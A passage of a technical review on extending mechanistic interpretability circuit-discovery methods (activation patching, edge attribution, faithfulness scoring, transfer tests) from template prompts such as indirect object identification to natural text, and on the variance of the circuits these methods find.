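# Extending Interpretability Methods from Prompt Templates to Natural Inputs

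## How explanations are found on templates, and what natural text takes away

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by studying its internals. Researchers pick something a trained language model does reliably and look for the parts of the model responsible. Many of the detailed results come from template prompts. A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place]", which a script fills with different words to make thousands of nearly identical prompts. Natural inputs are text as people write it or as a model receives it in use, such as emails, exam questions and chat messages, with no shared wording, length or subject.

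The difference between templates and natural text matters because people want explanations they can use on text that nobody prepared for an experiment. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the source of the field's most familiar template, argued that knowing a model's mechanisms helps researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and fix its errors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study. It warns that this habit makes circuit-finding look easier than it would be for an arbitrary task, and adds that attempts to find arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

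### What a transformer computes

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each token in their vocabulary to come next. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John".

The computation starts with a look-up that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, and each layer of the model adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as a sum:

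vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, what one component writes to it stays available to every later component.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a "query" vector, and at that position and each earlier one it computes a "key" and a "value" vector. The head gives each of these positions a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head at the final token "to" that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can therefore copy information about "Mary" to the position where the model predicts the next token. The MLP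 (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a non-linear function between them. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score (logit) for each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

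### Circuits and activation patching

Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so one can draw the model as a graph. Heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of this graph that by itself reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. If the subset is small, a person may be able to work out what each part does.

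To find one, a researcher needs a second, "corrupted" prompt to compare with the first, "clean" one. For the running example, it is "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to", with "Sally" replacing the second "John". The length and grammar are the same, but nothing marks John as the giver, so the model assigns Mary and John about equal probability. Hanna and colleagues built their corrupted inputs this way, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, do the same with a replacement name drawn at random. The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is large on the clean prompt and close to zero on the corrupted one.

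In activation patching, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores every activation. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt, but at one chosen edge gives the receiving component the stored value from the corrupted run. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal, and the researcher measures the new logit difference. If it collapses, that edge carried information needed to distinguish Mary from John. If it barely changes, the edge had little to do with the contrast between the two prompts.

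That last phrase is a restriction. Anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a person's name is due next, is the same in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore hold in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. In their example, which uses the same family of sentences, replacing a name with a random one makes the task choosing the right name over a random name, which is not the same as producing the right name.

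### Edge attribution

Exact patching needs one run of the model per edge, so more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. Both the number of edges and the price of a run grow with the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the measurement with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). The idea is a first-order Taylor expansion. If one knows how steeply the output changes as the activation on an edge changes, one can multiply that slope by the distance the patch would have moved the activation:

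score of edge u→v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of component u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of component v, taken on the clean run. The loss is the negative logit difference. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt, are enough to compute these terms for every edge.

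A slope at a single point can mislead. Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes Python docstrings and found a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27. The nastiest case is a plateau, where the slope at the clean activation is zero although moving all the way to the corrupted value would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a technique known as integrated gradients, hence the name EAP-IG. Instead of one gradient they average several, taken at m points on the straight line between the two prompts:

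score of edge u→v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL, with each gradient taken at the blended input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the token vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt. Five points were enough in their tests. The blend mixes each token of one prompt with the token at the same position in the other, which makes sense only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

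To find a circuit, researchers score every edge on every pair of prompts, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-ranking edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 percent of its edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

### The faithfulness score

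"Recover" needs a definition, and the common one is a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Now m stands for the behaviour measure, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. G is the full model and C is the circuit. To test C, one runs the clean prompt with every edge outside C set to its corrupted value. In the empty circuit, ∅, every edge is set to its corrupted value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit, and 2.44 for the circuit. Then f = (2.44 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.24 / 2.8 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80 percent of the gap between the empty circuit, which has no information about who gave the apple, and the full model. The ratio has no upper or lower limit. A circuit that omits components that lower the logit difference might reach 3.28 and score 1.1, and one with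 a lower logit difference than the empty circuit scores below zero. Such metrics are also not robust, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists among the known difficulties of circuit discovery.

By this score, EAP-IG clearly improves on EAP but doesn't fully replace exact patching. Hanna and colleagues tried all three on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG avoided this failure. On the Mary-and-John task, both estimates levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Mueller and colleagues later compared more methods on four models and found the same version of EAP-IG best on average, though exact patching was too slow to run on the larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*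 (2025) reports that newer entries to that benchmark have done well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution is unstable.

### The 2022 study of indirect object identification

The running example comes from a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to try to explain one complete behaviour of GPT-2 small. They wrote 15 templates in which two people are somewhere together and one gives or says something to the other, and used each template with the names in either order. A script filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all of them single tokens. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It gave the right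 name a higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that this name has occurred before. At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the name mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The signal mostly carries where the first "John" stood and, to a lesser degree, which name it was; in the team's patching experiments, the position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. Previous token heads supply the induction heads with the information they need, negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, and backup name movers take over if someone disables the regular ones.

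The 87 percent faithfulness usually cited for this circuit is calculated differently from the ratio above. Wang and colleagues took the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's, 0.46, which is 13 percent of the model's 3.56. They subtracted no baseline, so the figure would match the ratio only if the empty circuit scored zero. They also removed heads differently, by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, and they left all the MLPs in place.

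The team also put the circuit through harder tests and reported where it fell short. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so even on the template a high faithfulness score did not single out one explanation.

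They also ran a test that bears directly on natural text, adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John hands something over. Both names then occurred twice before the answer, and the model preferred the wrong one 23 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. With "John" in the extra sentence instead of "Mary", the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers could not fully explain them. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", but no prompt in the original data had a second "Mary", so adding one ordinary sentence produced a case the analysis did not cover.

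### What the template was doing

A person might describe the situation in the running example with a sentence like this invented one: "Mary came by the shop with John on Tuesday, and before they left he gave the apple he'd been saving to". A good model should complete it correctly, but almost none of the methods above apply to it as written.

Natural text lacks the predictable positions that templates provide. The 2022 circuit consists of heads at particular positions, such as the second mention of the subject or the token after the first mention. A script can locate these positions in a template, but the invented sentence has no second mention of John, only a "he". Averaging is also harder on natural text. Even 15 templates were too varied for a single average, since the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another, so Wang and colleagues computed their averages within each template.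 A natural sentence is in effect a template with one member, so there is nothing to average it with. EAP and EAP-IG don't need different prompts to line up with each other, because their edges join components rather than positions, but each clean prompt must still line up token for token with its corrupted copy.

Someone also has to write the corrupted copy. On the template, one rule, "replace the second mention of the subject", works for the whole dataset, which is how Mueller and colleagues could generate 40,000 examples. No such rule exists for the invented sentence, which could be changed in several ways. Changing "he" to "she" probably reverses the answer. Changing "John" to "Sally" leaves "he" with nobody to refer to. Changing "Mary" to "Peter" makes "he" ambiguous. Patching would find a different set of edges for each change, because each tests a different contrast. *Sparse Autoencoders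 Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) lists among its method's limitations that someone must carefully write negative examples close in meaning to the originals, yet different enough to switch the circuit off.

Scoring is also difficult on natural text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of when GPT-2 small gets IOI wrong, gives the single-token answer as one of its reasons for choosing the task. Even on the template, GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, and a logit difference between two names ignores all other tokens. Ignoring them is harmless when the experimenter has decided in advance to compare Mary with John. After the invented sentence, "her", "Mary" and "the" are all reasonable continuations, and the text doesn't determine which pair of logits to subtract.

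The multiple-choice questions in *MIB* give a rough idea of how much edge attribution depends on a fixed answer format. One of its datasets, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of real grade-school science questions in varied wording, each with four lettered options. The letters restore the single-token answer, and shuffling them is an easy way to make a corrupted input. For Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, the average distance between the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits and a perfect 1, taken over circuit sizes, was 0.11 on the easy questions and 0.22 on the hard ones. Random circuits scored 0.74. The same model and method scored 0.01 on IOI, but 0.14 on the benchmark's synthetic multiple-choice set, where every question is about the colour of an object. That is slightly worse than the score on the easy science questions. Varied wording therefore does not by itself make edge attribution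 fail, at least as long as the answer format stays fixed, but most natural text has no lettered options to fix it.

Finally, a template provides the unstated assumption that every example is an instance of one computation. Averaging edge scores over a dataset treats the examples this way. In the 2026 paper on data-driven discovery, Rai and colleagues point out that the standard workflow never checks this assumption and could not return two circuits if the examples needed two. The assumption is at least plausible when prompts differ only in their names. Held-out prompts do little to test it when they come from the same pattern, as in the private IOI test set in *MIB*, which is meant to assess generalisation and uses new names and objects. There is no reason to assume in advance that one computation covers sentences by different people on different subjects. The assumption is shaky even for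 the IOI task, where uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the circuit can fail systematically on some benign inputs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts.

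## Testing whether an explanation holds on other inputs

In a transfer test, a researcher finds a circuit on one set of prompts and scores it on another to see whether it holds beyond its template. Rai and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 on 32 small datasets and three models, and their method can serve as a general procedure.

### How to run a transfer test

The first step is to write down which inputs the explanation should cover. "This circuit does IOI" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whether sentences about three people, or about "Person X" and "Person Y", count. Rai and colleagues fixed the relation between input and answer and let the rest vary. In all their IOI prompts, the answer is the person mentioned in the opening clause but not yet in the closing clause.

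The next step is to build variants that each change one thing, so that a failure can be traced to that change. For IOI, the variants changed the complexity (two people give something to a third, or a filler sentence comes in between), the syntax (the names swap places, or the verb becomes passive) or the domain (letters replace names). In another task, they changed only the position of the item in question. Changing exactly one thing is hard. The letter prompts also repeat the word "Person" before every label, and "John was given a drink by" makes John the receiver instead of the giver, although the right answer is still the other name.

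The model must also be able to do each variant, or a low score may only reflect the variant's difficulty. GPT-2 small got 99.6 percent of IOI prompts right when the subject came first, but 60.8 percent when there were three people. The team left out whole tasks when a model did too badly on them.

The researcher then finds a separate circuit on each variant, with the same method and the same number of edges. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per variant for discovery and 200 others for testing, and kept the top 5 percent of edges by EAP-IG score. The researcher next checks that each circuit explains its own variant, because comparing circuits that don't gives no information about transfer. All 69 scores for EAP-IG circuits on their own variants were above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 were below 0.3.

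Scoring every circuit on every variant gives a grid. The quantity of interest is the shortfall of a visiting circuit Cᵢ, found on variant i, against the circuit Cⱼ that belongs to variant j:

shortfall from i to j = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so the full model and the empty circuit contribute the same values to both. Comparing a circuit's score on the dataset it was found on with its score on another dataset would also reflect any difference between the datasets themselves.

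A small shortfall can arise by chance, because 200 prompts are only a sample. The team used a bootstrap to estimate the size of this effect. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's test set and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on them. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, but floors ranged from 0.013 in arithmetic to 0.219 in one model's entity-binding variants.

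The floor accounts only for chance variation in the test prompts, not for noise in circuit discovery. Two circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, so a shortfall just above the floor is weak evidence.

### Results for 136 pairs of variants

The experiment used 32 variants of four tasks: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), five of addition, and three of sequence completion (continuing a repeated series of tokens). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team paired only variants that differ along a single axis and dropped one pair whose scores were too unstable to test, which left 136 pairs.

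| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers (two per pair) succeeded. Three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that case.

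Three of the seven complete failures came from changing names to letters in IOI, which broke transfer in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The fourth IOI failure was between three-person and filler prompts in Llama, and the three entity-binding failures all involved questions about the last item in a list. Some margins were small; for one entity-binding pair, the smaller shortfall was 0.059, against a floor of 0.053.

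Failures in this count can also be too small to matter. No circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because the noise floors were just as small. Rewording the question from "What is the addition of" to "How much is" made almost no difference.

Edge overlap alone would not have predicted these outcomes. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise recommends scoring each circuit on every condition before concluding from different edges that the mechanisms differ.

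All 32 variants are templates, so the experiment tests only one change at a time between similar templates. A natural sentence usually differs from a template in syntax, complexity and domain at once. If a single change often causes a measurable loss, we should not assume that a circuit still holds when all three change together.

### An example from entity binding

The clearest loss came from changing only which object in the list was the correct answer. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, starting with text such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H". It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box E contains the", which is correctly completed by "fan". The answer is the first object in the list in variant P1 and the eighth in P8. The corrupted copy keeps the list but ends with a sentence about a box that is not in it.

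These are the scores for Qwen:

| Circuit found on | Score on P1 | Score on P8 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (first object) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| P8 (eighth object) | 1.22 | 0.93 |

On P8, the P1 circuit scores 0.27 and P8's own circuit scores 0.93. This shortfall of 0.66 is three times the largest noise floor in the experiment. The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the P1 circuit's score on P1, but the full table of scores gives 0.80, so the P1 circuit's score falls by 0.53 from P1 to P8.

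The loss is also abrupt, since the P1 circuit still scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh objects. Someone who tested it on only a few middle positions would have concluded that it generalises fairly well. In the other direction, the P8 circuit scored higher on P1 than P1's own circuit did, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer. In Llama, the same pair failed in both directions, with shortfalls of 0.39 and 0.18, so the one-way transfer does not hold in every model.

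### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for why a circuit might transfer in only one direction between prompt variants. One variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. Three-person IOI in Llama fits the first explanation, presumably because a circuit that can rule out two givers can also rule out one. The circuit from three-person prompts scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, above the two-person circuit's own 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit.

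The full grids also suggest that one of the two circuits may simply be better. In GPT-2 small, swapping the order of the two names was enough to produce a one-way pair. The circuit from subject-first prompts also beat the native circuits on filler prompts (0.89 against 0.56), passive prompts (0.85 against 0.52) and three-person prompts (0.68 against 0.56). It is hard to see why a mechanism for subject-first sentences would cover all of these. More likely, EAP-IG happened to choose better edges on the subject-first data. A successful transfer may therefore reflect a weak native circuit more than a general transferred one, so every transfer result should be reported with the native circuit's score.

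The pass rule is also flawed because a circuit can fail only by scoring too low. In Qwen, the circuit from lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning its gap over the empty circuit was nearly twice the full model's. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, even though a circuit that exceeds the model by that much is not reproducing what the model does.

### A circuit that outperformed the model

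In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found by adding a sentence. They summarise the circuit's supposed algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. This algorithm should work on any sentence with one repeated name but fail if both names are repeated, because then no name is left.

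To test this, they inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the usual prompt, so that Mary and John each occur twice. In another format, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times. They generated 200 prompts per format and compared the full model's logit difference with that of the original circuit.

| Prompt format | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
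|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's preference for the right name weakened with each added mention of Mary, from odds of about 33 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The circuit's preference stayed strong, although its algorithm should have failed. The circuit would have passed the test almost perfectly if only accuracy had been measured.

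This happens because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing every path outside it with an average value. In the original prompts only John was repeated, so the only path into the duplicate token heads that mattered was the one from the second "John", and Wang and colleagues kept only that one. In the new prompts, the second "Mary" also activates these heads in the full model, but the averaging removes that path from the isolated circuit. The heads then detect that John is repeated but not that Mary is, so the later heads suppress John and the circuit outputs "Mary", an answer that is in effect produced by the test procedure. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

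Attention patterns support this account. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads, head 6 in layer 8, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly.

The researchers repeated the original search on the new formats and found the same 26 heads. They only had to add paths from the extra mentions of Mary to the original 110 edges, which took ten more edges for the format with two mentions and 20 more for the format with three. With these added, the circuit's logit difference dropped to a little under 80 percent of the model's, which made the circuit worse at the task but closer to the model. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.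 That is fair for the heads, which kept their roles, but neither the original set of edges nor the three-step algorithm carried over. How the model decides which repeated name to suppress is still partly unknown. The model did better when Mary came first, and the team's best candidate for the component that decides is an early head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

This particular leak requires a circuit with paths tied to positions in the prompt. The edges that Rai and colleagues used join components regardless of position, so their scores above 1 must have other causes. In both cases, evaluators should compare the circuit with what the model does and count a score above 1 as a mismatch too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach by measuring how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer from a list of candidates, with separate figures for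 prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit that always gives the right answer would agree with the model on every prompt in the first group and on none in the second.

### Failures that an average hides

Researchers can find inputs on which a circuit fails by changing the template or by searching for the worst cases within it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes the second approach with three published circuits. The first is the IOI circuit. The second, also in GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

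They compared the circuit's predictions with the model's by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over every token t

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. The result is zero if p(t) and q(t) are equal for every token and positive otherwise.

For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. When the corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's place and object, as in the original work, the IOI circuit had a mean divergence of 0.59 and a median of 0.42. The worst pair reached 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The year circuit was much steadier, with a mean of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60, so a circuit need not have a long tail of failures.

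The inputs on which the circuit fails look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases listed for this setting, the circuit repeats the giver's name and the input uses the "had a lot of fun" wording. Seven of them involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but they did not find the mechanism, and the list also includes basketballs, which are not romantic.

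They also ran a harsher version in which any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one. The IOI circuit's mean divergence then rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. They defend this version because the published explanation does not use the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. But the original search compared prompts that shared both, so it could not have found edges that carry only shared information. The matched version is therefore the fairer test of the claims about the circuit, and the circuit has serious failures there too.

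An average conceals such failures partly because they are rare. In the matched test, the worst thousandth of the pairs contributed less than 0.01 to the mean of 0.59, so repairing all of them would hardly change it. When logit differences are averaged, errors can also cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest. Both averages are 3, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, although the circuit is off by 1 logit on every prompt. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel.

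Scoring inputs one by one carries another risk, because faithfulness divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, which can be tiny on a single prompt. If the logit difference is 0.3 for the model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 0.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5, although the circuit is only 0.4 away from the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extremely poor scores on individual samples to this division, and measures the distance between circuit and model instead. The same problem explains the pair that Rai and colleagues excluded. On one variant with coloured boxes, Qwen's full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same, and the noise floor was about 1.22.

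Researchers can report a high percentile of the plain distance or the divergence as well as an average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many inputs this takes. If a researcher draws 59 inputs at random, the chance that all their divergences fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The largest divergence is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence, though it may be a loose one. Using the sample's 96th percentile as the bound, with the same confidence, takes 1,282 inputs. A similarly tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 percent confidence, takes about 31,000.

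A sample like this cannot bound the discrepancy on the worst input, and the percentiles apply only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. The IOI prompts in this study used only eight objects, and the researchers expect larger discrepancies on inputs they did not test.

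## Deciding whether a different circuit is a different mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on "The keys on the cabinet" and another on "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent knows are kind"), and the two circuits share few edges. The model may use different mechanisms to work out whether the next verb should be singular or plural, or it may use the same mechanism both times while the circuit search picks different edges. Two papers from 2026 studied this question and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

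### Circuits that change with the template

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses 1,000 prompts per task, written in different templates, and finds a separate circuit for each prompt. The tasks are subject–verb agreement, IOI, and completing a date range with a later year. The models are GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which is from a family of open models with public training text.

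They compared the prompts in two ways. First, they ranked all edges by absolute score for each prompt, then made a rank map with UMAP, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map, to see which prompts had similar rankings. Second, they measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits of every pair of prompts. They generally made the circuits large enough for the average distance between faithfulness and 1 to fall below 0.2.

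In GPT-2 small, the templates for the agreement task split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Results also differed by template on the other tasks and in the second model. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, the researchers concluded that finding a comprehensive circuit for it "may be an unattainable goal". They found no strong evidence that training sparser models solves the problem.

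Pure noise would have lowered the overlap everywhere, but overlap within each group was high, so the template affects which edges score highest. The IOI evidence is weaker because even circuits with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the edges in GPT-2 small, missed the 0.2 target.

It is harder to accept that endless templates mean endless circuits. The agreement dataset has 15 pairs of templates, yet the circuits formed only two clear groups. The position of the noun that the corrupted prompt changes may explain the split. In six pairs, that noun is the last word, so its number is available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, and attention heads have to carry the information forward. If the two groups match this division, the model does compute something different for each, but two circuits might cover all 15 pairs.

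The overlap between two circuits cannot settle whether they are different mechanisms, and the paper gives only one example of running each prompt's circuit on the other prompt. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges, and shared 164. On the teachers prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the senators circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. On the senators prompt, the teachers circuit still favoured the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. One pair is not enough to show how often circuits fail to transfer.

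### Separating sampling noise from rephrasing

A circuit can also change when the template stays the same and only the sample of prompts changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this noise in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

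They then repeated circuit discovery with EAP-IG after three kinds of change to the dataset. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were the same three as above. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| Change to the dataset | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
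| New datasets from the same broader distribution | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits least. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* cites this study for the claim that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but these averages are evidence against that claim.

These results don't show that rephrasing is harmless, though. The team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the rows cover different tasks. Also, in one comparison of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. In circuits this small, a single edge can change the overlap substantially. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75.

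Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They also distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data.

### A scoring formula that reduces the noise

Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG scores edges. Imagine moving the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. Let aᵏ be one number in the activation on an edge after k steps, and let gᵏ be the slope of the behaviour measure with respect to that number. In this notation, the EAP-IG score given earlier is the total movement times the average slope:

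integrated-gradients score = (aᴷ − a⁰) · (1/K) Σ gᵏ, for k = 0, …, K − 1

The alternative in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, called conductance-based EAP or CEAP, multiplies each slope by the movement that took place in that step:

conductance score = Σ gᵏ · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ), for k = 0, …, K − 1

Both methods score an edge by adding up the scores of all the numbers in its activation. The two formulas agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but in a non-linear network it usually doesn't.

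The paper's counterexample shows that integrated gradients can rank activations in the wrong order. One activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so it changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. A second activation moves by 1 in each step with a slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1. Conductance gives these same values and ranks the second activation higher. Integrated gradients multiplies each activation's total movement by its average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for the first and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for the second. (The paper prints both integrated-gradients scores three times too large, but their order is the same.) The error comes from the middle step, where the first activation moves furthest but has no effect on the output.

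The researchers proved that conductance always ranks such branches correctly when the output is a plain sum of their separate effects. A transformer is more complicated, so they also tested stability directly. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit on each, and compared the circuits template by template. Across four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. They were not consistently more faithful, so CEAP makes circuits more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. The template groups described above came from CEAP scores, so they are less likely to be a by-product of EAP-IG's noise.

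### Circuits that change with word frequency

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the prompt pattern fixed and varies only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target, which followed those five words the first time. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that samples all four according to how common each word is. Because rare words tend to be longer, the researchers matched word lengths across the bands.

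They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that replaces the value of one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a threshold. The corrupted prompt has other words from the same band in place of the five repeated words. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent samples for each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

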